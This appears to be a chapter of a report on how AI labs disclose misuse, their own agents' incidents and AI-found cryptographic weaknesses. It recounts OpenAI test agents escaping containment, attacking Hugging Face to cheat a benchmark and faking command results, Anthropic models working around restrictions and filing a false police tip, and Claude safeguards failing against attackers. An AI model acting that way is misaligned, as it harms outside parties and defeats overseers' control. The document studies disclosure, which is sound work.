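Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its six main hacking cases have sections of indicators. The report doesn't explain why Anthropic has now published them, so it is unclear whether the critics had any influence. The table shows these six cases and two others that have indicators.

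| Case | Public indicators | Other leads for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state spies | Yes | Seven named malware tools and a link to a Microsoft report |
| GTG-50014, data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters gang | Storage locations, Telegram groups and network addresses | Aliases and a domain name |
| GTG-50021, sellers of fake Claude access | Yes | An alias |
| GTG-50020, thieves of AI access keys | Network addresses | A description of the attackers' workflows |
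| GTG-50029, a French-speaking political hacker | Network addresses, domains and services | A named search tool and a newly found WordPress flaw |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | None | A description of their search for flaws, with no product named |
| GTG-30006, an Iranian malware builder | Traces on infected machines, control channels and network behaviour | A named spying program, SECOMS64 |
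| GTG-15001, a dating-app fraud | Domains, a network address and app identifiers | Brand names of the apps |

The Russian case shows how links to other firms' reports help. The attackers broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used that access to send malware to guests. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic then reported what else the same attackers had done, including copying the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. This gave any drone company that had ignored Microsoft's report because it was about hotels a reason to read it. Outsiders could also compare the two accounts, although Anthropic's came second and may have relied partly on Microsoft's.

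The most serious gap is in the one hacking case without indicators. GTG-10007 used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. In one month, one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment. The group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. Anthropic names neither the products nor their makers, which is sensible if the flaws have no patch. But the report doesn't say whether the makers know about the flaws. It says only in general terms that Anthropic shared intelligence with industry partners "where appropriate". It also doesn't say whether anyone has fixed the WordPress flaw, which GTG-50029 used against at least four websites.

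Anthropic's dashboard already tracks flaws that Claude finds for defenders, including whether the maintainers have patched them. Flaws that Claude finds for attackers are more urgent, because an attacker already knows about them. Anthropic could publish how many of these flaws there are, how many it has reported to the makers and how many have been patched, without naming any product.

Easterly's question about what AI added also remains largely open. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights the claim that lone operators can now do what used to require skilled teams. The cases make this plausible. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But Anthropic doesn't say how long skilled people with ordinary tools would have needed, so readers can't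 tell how much Claude sped up the attack.

Anthropic disclosed failures of its own safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, but the safeguards worked less consistently on the group's other requests. In a surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. Reporting failures as well as successes gives outsiders a better idea of how much misuse a company might be missing, though Anthropic gives no estimate. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample.

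### How other companies' reports compare

In October 2025, a month before the GTG-1002 report, two other companies published technical material on attackers they believed were linked to China and used AI. The table compares that material with Anthropic's reports and one from Google.

| Report | Subject | Technical material | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volexity, October 2025 | A hacking group that used language models | Indicators and techniques | The Stack |
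| OpenAI, October 2025 | Misuse of its models, including for simple programs that control malware | Behaviour mapped to ATT&CK | The Stack |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | GTG-1002 | Stages of the attack, without indicators | Anthropic |
| Google, early 2026 | Attempts to copy a model's abilities by querying it on a large scale | A tracker of such attempts | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Seven areas of misuse | Indicators in most hacking cases, and malware names | Anthropic |

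Volexity's report shows that a company can publish indicators for this kind of campaign. But Volexity is a security firm that investigates break-ins, so it could collect traces from victims and had no safeguards of its own to protect. It also had to infer that the attackers used AI from oddities such as nonsensical decisions, while a lab can see the prompts. OpenAI's position was closer to Anthropic's, and its mapping saved readers the work that MITRE did for GTG-1002. Google's tracker is harder to compare because the labs themselves are the targets, so its details matter most to other labs.

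### What to publish, and when

AI makes indicators go out of date even faster. GTG-20006 used agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until they didn't. A hash of the old file won't catch the rebuilt one, though victims can still use it to find out whether the attackers got in earlier. A lab that wants to help block attacks therefore has to publish within days. Anthropic's threat reports came out in March, August and November 2025 and then in September 2026. In the dating-app case, Anthropic observed an address in April and published it in September.

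A lab should publish indicators as soon as it has warned the known victims and investigators no longer need secrecy, and publish the full account later. Private channels can be even faster. Graham asked Congress for "good and quick and sensitive" ones, according to Axios. But companies outside those channels may get nothing until the lab publishes.

Publishing quickly makes mistakes more likely, and a bare list of addresses can do harm. Attackers often route their traffic through commercial services that innocent people also use, so a company that blocks every listed address may lock out its own customers. Each entry needs the date the lab saw the address and a note on whether the attacker controlled it. The dating-app entry includes both for its network address.

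In the later report, the lab should explain what the attackers did, map it to known techniques and give the evidence for naming a culprit. It should define any figure such as "80 to 90%", describe where the model fell short of what the attackers needed and where the lab's safeguards didn't work, and say whether the makers of any flawed software have been told. The lab can keep victims' names, detection rules and the details of unpatched flaws private. If it also withholds indicators, it should give its reason and a date for reconsidering, as Anthropic already sets deadlines for publishing flaws in other people's software.

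## What should a lab publish when its own AI agents break into systems?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on the ExploitGym benchmark and had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out through a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some of them because of the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI learned its agents were responsible.

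Unlike a lab reporting on criminals, a lab whose own agents break into systems is itself at fault, and it also holds most of the evidence.

### Who knew what, and when

The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
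| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the package server. They rebuild it, tell its maker about the flaw and resume testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents did it |
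| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the stolen credentials and then to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, within about a day of finding the connection. But it was slow to notice what its agents were doing, despite three warnings before they reached Hugging Face, so a promise to disclose incidents promptly after discovery would have made no difference. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't recognize the significance of the message board in early July.

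In May, agents had also used Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack, so warning Hugging Face in May might not have prevented it. But if OpenAI had followed up on what its team saw and given that warning, Hugging Face would at least have known whom to ask in July.

### How the story changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a victim can work out alone. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and could tell that an autonomous system had carried them out, but not which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody can download. The company fixed the flaws, reported the break-in to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

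OpenAI was able to identify the models involved from its logs. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and called the incident "unprecedented". It also said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own servers, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect that activity to the attack on Hugging Face. The statement didn't mention the earlier alerts. Readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face, when it had missed the attack.

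A week later Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The bullet points were still useful because they named the package software, which Hugging Face hadn't done, and disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face then changed its report to make clear that the agents had not hacked Modal, a cloud company, but had used an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers was running. Forlini says Hugging Face made this change quietly. OpenAI dated its updates, which is better practice, because a Modal customer who had read the first version of Hugging Face's report needed to know that it had changed.

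Both companies initially misjudged why the agents broke in. OpenAI said the models were trying to get the benchmark's solutions. In a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face also mentioned reference solutions and inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. The agents were trying to cheat, but they no longer needed the solutions.

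### What METR found, and what it couldn't examine

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the figure of 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were involved.

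Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, in case it rejected answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

This correction matters to every lab that uses the benchmark. A lab that believed the July account might only have kept the solutions off the internet. Wijk and colleagues' account suggests that labs should also remove impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the assigned flaw, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given such tasks.

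OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, agreed seven questions with the investigators and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators therefore didn't examine the activity in May, the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. They could not run the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property.

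The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues also admitted they were aware that they might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

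*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* was at least partly independent of OpenAI. The investigators took no payment, OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data, and they contradicted its account of the motive. A reader commenting on the version posted to the forum LessWrong therefore went too far in writing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the investigators couldn't test the most reassuring claim in OpenAI's own report, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. They hadn't seen that report before publication, and safeguards were outside their remit, so in August readers had only OpenAI's own statement to rely on.

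### Other labs search their logs

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Willison's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models had compromised systems at three organisations during tests with an outside contractor, Irregular. Anthropic said the prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. AISI then disclosed an incident in its own testing, in which it had not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

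The best argument for publishing such incidents is that if Anthropic had noticed and disclosed the April case at the time, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own test environment before July.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how often the models misbehave, because the total includes runs without an internet connection, in which an agent could not break into anyone's systems. The rate among runs with a connection would be more useful to other labs.

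Anthropic's explanation was also incomplete. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described a much wider search. In one case, Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. The false prompt was still Anthropic's mistake, but correcting it might not be enough to stop a model that discounts such evidence.

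On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

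The police had a point, because a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or thrown suspicion on an innocent person, and Anthropic couldn't know from its own logs whether anybody had acted on it. The two-month delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten the first, while a phone call may be enough to shorten the second, so an incident report should give the date the lab noticed the problem and the date it told those affected.

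### Why a lab might prefer not to look

OpenAI probably couldn't have kept the Hugging Face attack secret for long, because Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. Anthropic's admission was more voluntary, because nobody was likely to trace a spam message in Philadelphia back to Claude. The admission brought public criticism that Anthropic would have avoided by staying silent.

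OpenAI's admission also brought legal trouble. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking answers from the company. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of promising the public strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta further alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack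 of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it has published. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A lab that never searched its logs would have had no such number to disclose, so other labs' lawyers may conclude that searching for incidents is as risky as reporting them.

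However, the suit also alleges that OpenAI misled people, and a lab that had described its test environment accurately beforehand would have less to fear from that claim. The fixed penalties are also small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 80 incidents counted as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants would total $400,000. A court might count many more violations, and California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Lost business could cost OpenAI even more, because it sells agents to companies that have to trust them with their systems.

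### How far aviation and data breaches are a guide

Airlines and aircraft makers also have reasons to hide their mistakes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates crashes. It can demand records and writes its own conclusions, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Pilots can report their own errors to a separate scheme run by NASA. If they report an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty.

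The LessWrong critic wanted outside investigators to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". With those powers, METR could have chosen its own dates and asked why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. METR has proposed that labs log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the labs' own findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

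Data-breach laws make companies notify people whose personal information has been exposed, so they would not cover a false police tip, which exposes nobody's data. Even a law written for AI could miss these incidents. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a US bill that cites the Hugging Face attack would exempt "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its reporting duty.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. An airline can't easily hide a crash, whereas the only trace of an agent's misbehaviour may be in logs that nobody has read. A duty to report therefore achieves little unless the lab must also search its logs. Crash investigators can also rely on flight recorders that the crew can't rewrite, whereas agents had faked command results in at least 7% of the transcripts METR studied, apparently as small experiments.

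Protection from penalties also suits pilots better than labs. OpenAI designed the test environment and kept using it after several warnings, and full immunity would have given it less reason to be careful. A better rule would protect labs that report near misses, in which agents escape but don't touch anyone else's systems, and keep labs liable for harm to outsiders. NASA's scheme similarly excludes accidents and crimes.

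### What an incident report should contain

As soon as a lab knows whose systems its agents have entered, it should privately tell the owners which accounts and credentials the agents used and when. It should publish a short notice within days, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first notice, which is reasonable for an attack of this size. The table lists what a full report should include at a minimum.

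| Contents | Why these cases call for it |
|---|---|
| Separate dates for the first action, the first alert, the discovery, and the warning to victims | Police in Philadelphia complained of a single two-month delay |
| Warnings that staff missed or dismissed, and why | OpenAI let a test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| Each system the agents entered, and what its owner has confirmed | Hugging Face had to clarify that Modal itself was not hacked |
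| The models, their instructions and the safeguards in force | Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access |
| Evidence of motive, with excerpts from the agents' reasoning | METR corrected the first account of what the agents wanted |
| The number of runs searched, and how many had internet access | A count such as OpenAI's 80 incidents means little without a total |
| What outside investigators were not allowed to examine | METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards |
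| Dated corrections | Both labs' first explanations were incomplete |

OpenAI's August report met several of these conditions but left out the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR filled part of the gap by reporting that the agents were instructed to use only the assigned flaw. This rules out the excuse that the agents thought any method was allowed.

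As in a report on outside attackers, the lab can withhold unpatched flaws and victims' names. OpenAI, for example, called one company "Organization 1". The lab can also leave out live credentials and working attack code, but it should include any disagreements with the victim's account. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. If a lab labelled its findings that way, readers could see which ones nobody outside the lab had confirmed.

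## What should a lab say about a weakness that cannot be fixed quickly?

By the time Hugging Face announced the break-in, it had fixed the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. A lab that finds a weakness in widely used cryptography can't wait for a fix in the same way, because the repair takes years. Between 30 November and 5 December 2026, Anthropic published one set of cryptographic findings in full, and then Anthropic and OpenAI announced another set with almost no details.

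### Why replacing cryptography takes years

When a browser first connects to a website, the two have to agree on a secret key even though an eavesdropper may see everything they send. They do this with public-key cryptography. Each side keeps one number private and sends a second number calculated from it, and an eavesdropper would take impossibly long to work back from the public number to the private one. Similar mathematics lets a website sign its messages, so that the browser can tell the real site from an impostor.

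In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a way for a quantum computer to quickly reverse the calculations that public-key cryptography relies on. Cloudflare's *NIST’s pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) explains that this would break nearly all the public-key cryptography in use. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to do it. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and relies on different mathematical problems, which researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

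curl's maintainers could fix its password mix-up on their own, but a new cryptographic method works only if both ends of a connection support it. Firefox has offered post-quantum key agreement since October 2024. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* puts the share of Firefox connections that use it at 52%, because some web servers still don't support it. Signatures are further behind. No publicly trusted certificate authority, the kind of organisation that vouches for a website's identity, issues post-quantum certificates yet. Some devices also have a signature check built into their hardware, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that owners may have to replace them, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

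The move from SHA-1 to SHA-2, two methods of computing digital fingerprints, was an earlier and simpler change that began in 2005. SC Media's *You need to prepare for post-quantum cryptography now. Here's why* reports that the move was supposed to take five years and took about 12.

Even a finished migration can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. A spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when it has the means, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If a hospital switches in 2027, any records it sent in 2026 that were copied could still be decrypted.

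### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models found. The most prominent describes how a quantum computer could attack some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As the problems get larger, the work this attack requires grows much more slowly than with earlier attacks, but at the sizes people use, the new attack takes far longer. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards.

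The result matters mainly to people who design future standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA build their lattices from blocks of a fixed size, and their stronger versions use more blocks. The new attack improves as the blocks get bigger, so bigger blocks would add less security than designers had thought. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in these "structured" lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, which are less efficient.

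Publishing all this carried little risk, since nobody can run the attack, and it let other researchers check the work. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also released the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

Anthropic had taken a similar approach in July, when Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore its previous security, which would remove much of the method's appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Because HAWK was still experimental, full publication protected future users while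 doing almost no harm to current ones.

On 16 November, two weeks before publishing the lattice papers, Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers. It also sent drafts to the US government. Several of the reviewers were among the 21 researchers who launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 29 November to advise on how to disclose cryptographic breaks. Its members serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). CIRG published its assessment on the same day as the papers. It advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum methods, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the older methods.

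### Two weeks of rumours

The secret didn't hold for those two weeks. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the labs were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic "bombshells", according to a timeline in the newsletter thezvi. The next day, the journal *Nature* ran an explainer on the rumour that AI had cracked internet encryption. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) recounts that by the weekend people were speculating about RSA-2048, a widely used public-key method. Early on 29 November Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to CIRG's new website. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, and Weis had to explain that the group was independent and that the link wasn't an announcement. Someone Anthropic had briefed also posted a hash of the main paper's title, and others reversed the hash the next morning.

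Many people who had feared the worst were angry when the papers turned out to contain no practical threat. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, said "everyone who kept this secret for weeks caused unnecessary panic". Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to outsiders to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused alarm in boardrooms as well as on social media, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

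The delay was reasonable. In July Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a common encryption method, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the attack was correct. Two weeks of outside review for four papers isn't long by comparison. The silence after the rumours started was harder to defend. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) wished that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure, but most people didn't know what they were waiting for. CIRG promised a statement on its website but gave no date.

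Eurasia Review suggests short, dated notices that separate what is known, what remains confidential and what people need to do. Anthropic could have published one on 26 November, saying that it would soon release theoretical results with no practical effect on systems in use.

However, people wanted a broader assurance that AI hadn't weakened any of the cryptography they relied on, and Anthropic probably couldn't have given it. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the Financial Times reported that, before the rumours began, the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some of their research after a different discovery. If that is right, at least one of the labs already knew about a more serious weakness. A lab in that position can truthfully deny a rumour about one finding, but people may take the denial to cover everything, as happened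 on 30 November. Anthropic said only that the lattice results had no practical consequences, but Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm, dismissed the whole episode as a "nothingburger". Two days later the US government announced that AI companies had found problems in cryptography already in use.

### The warning without details

The government made two announcements on 2 December that differed in tone. The NSA told the owners of national security systems that there was a "significant threat" and that they should speed up their migration immediately. A joint statement from the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented this as a disagreement, though the NSA took part in both announcements. Steve Povolny of the security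 firm Exabeam told ITPro that they addressed different questions. The joint statement was about whether attackers could break much cryptography today, while the NSA was also worried about stolen data that has to stay secret for years.

The labs' statement on 5 December ruled out an immediate threat "to the public", which doesn't necessarily cover an embassy or a defence company. The wording therefore also allows a more worrying explanation, that the threat was immediate but limited to a few targets. Mozilla's engineers, whom nobody had briefed on the discoveries, decided to assume that a well-funded state might already be able to attack a few valuable targets.

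Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery on 3 December. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* and HeadTopics report that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid". He said it concerned algorithms in current use, but that people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts.

Some of the confusion was avoidable. The Journal's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) told its readers that the US agencies had called for upgrades "after Anthropic's findings", meaning the lattice papers. A company that believed this might have thought ML-KEM was the method in danger and put off adopting it, when the government wanted companies to adopt it faster. OpenAI and Anthropic cleared this up in a joint statement on 5 December, which said that the new weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.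 The labs or the government could have said so on 2 December at little risk, because the NSA was already telling everyone to move to those standards.

The table compares the two disclosures.

| | Lattice papers, 30 November | Joint statement, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography affected | Structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use | Some cryptography that protects the internet, not named |
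| Danger | None at the key sizes in use | No immediate threat to the public |
| Details made public | Four papers, with the main claims in Lean | No methods or exact dates of discovery |
| Outside assessment | CIRG, on the same day | US and British governments, without details |
| Advice | Continue the move to post-quantum methods, and be ready to switch again | Make the move faster |

Bitcoin uses digital signatures to authorise payments, so Bitcoin holders had reason to worry. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had said that Anthropic's lattice research posed no immediate threat to Bitcoin or Ethereum, but after the NSA's warning some investors called for an immediate switch to post-quantum methods, according to The Block.

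It is unclear whether the labs paused their research. *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi* cites an Axios report that the NSA had also sent its request to Google and that outsiders didn't know which companies had complied. The labs' statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as a sign that the tests were continuing. That is plausible, but the labs didn't say so directly.

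Goldwasser's argument is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't settle how much to publish. The NSA reportedly also wanted the work confined to small teams that coordinate with it. This would reduce the risk of leaks but give more influence to an agency that may want to keep some weaknesses for its own use.

### What defenders can do without the details

A company can replace all of the older methods without knowing which one is weak. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA told the owners of national security systems to list where they use public-key cryptography and to put post-quantum requirements into new purchases. They should deal early with devices that are hard to update. If they can't fix a system immediately, they should isolate and monitor it, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to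 strengthen defenses*.

The warning prompted action within a day. Cloudflare moved its target date for a complete transition from 2029 to 2027 and said it would require critical suppliers to protect its data with post-quantum methods by the end of that year, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). Mozilla said Firefox would favour stronger versions of the older methods when a server doesn't support the new ones. NIST promised an earlier date for retiring the older standards but hasn't yet set one.

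These steps are possible because the labs could name a safe replacement without revealing the weakness. If they had found a practical attack on ML-KEM instead, telling people to stop using it would have revealed which method was broken, and many companies would have had no better method to switch to. A warning without details is most useful when defenders can follow the same advice whichever method has failed.

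Issuing a warning but withholding the method can be better than either silence or full publication. As an invented example, suppose that the migration takes 4 years if the labs say nothing, 2.5 years if they issue a bare warning, and 2 years if they publish everything, and that attackers have a 30% chance each year of finding the weakness themselves. On average, attackers could then use the weakness against systems that haven't migrated for about 1.9 years if the labs say nothing, 0.8 years if they issue a warning, and the whole 2 years if they publish everything.

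The warning may also encourage attackers to search. But even if it doubled the rate at which they found the weakness, the average would rise only to 1.3 years. Full publication would be better than a warning only if attackers had more than about an 86% chance of finding the weakness each year. Two labs found weaknesses separately, so the true chance may be well above 30%, but both had unreleased frontier models, which most attackers lack. The calculation also leaves out recorded traffic. A published method would let anyone with enough computing power read old messages, which strengthens the case against publishing.

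The main drawback of the missing details is that outsiders can't judge how urgent the problem is. The labs' deadline is the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The NCSC still advises organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, and Whitehouse called that timetable "sufficient". A hospital can't tell whether the labs are being extremely careful or the British timetable is too slow. The labs are more attractive targets than most hospitals, which may partly explain their earlier deadline. The labs could have helped by saying which kinds of organisation should follow their schedule and which can follow the government's.

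Publishing the method later won't be completely safe either. A software flaw is mostly harmless once everyone has installed a patch, but a cryptographic weakness stays useful for as long as someone holds recorded traffic worth reading. The labs have given no date for releasing their methods, and they may not be able to name a safe one yet. They could still set a date for reconsidering, or a condition, such as a certain share of sensitive traffic having moved to post-quantum encryption.

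### What a migration reveals

People outside the labs immediately started looking for clues. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had received a briefing and couldn't share all the details. According to techAU's *Current cryptography has a flaw*, he added that Cloudflare's forthcoming plans would give "some indication of what we think the time frame is". The labs' own deadline is a similar clue, because when companies that know the secret bring their plans forward by years, attackers learn that the discovery is probably worth searching for.

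The order in which a company replaces its methods could reveal more than the deadline does. Anyone can connect to a public server and see which methods it accepts. If several briefed companies dropped one old method months before the others, attackers would have a good idea which method to examine. Mozilla's published plan carries less of this risk because its engineers were making their own guesses. Briefed companies can reduce the risk by moving the most sensitive data first and retiring all the older methods on one schedule, though the weakest method may then stay in use longer.

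Observers can also see signals that aren't there. Cloudflare's first version of a joint industry statement listed SpaceX as a signatory, and a later version didn't. techAU examined the edits closely, but Elon Musk said he had missed the request to include the company.

Official reassurances can also narrow attackers' search. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key methods, could be vulnerable. That advice gives attackers little help because it covers almost everything. Announcing that one method was safe would reassure the companies that use it, but it would also leave attackers with fewer methods to check.

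### Publishing the attacks that failed

In a statement that thezvi quotes at length, CIRG also asks labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had made a similar request on 20 November. Peikert also wanted academic cryptographers to have access to the strongest models and enough computing time to test them, and argued that uncertainty about AI's results could push people away from methods that aren't weak.

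Failed attacks matter because nobody can prove that most cryptographic methods are secure. People trust these methods because capable researchers have tried and failed to break them. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT and another member of CIRG, told NPR that testing by people with the best AI models is the only thing that would make us trust cryptography more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

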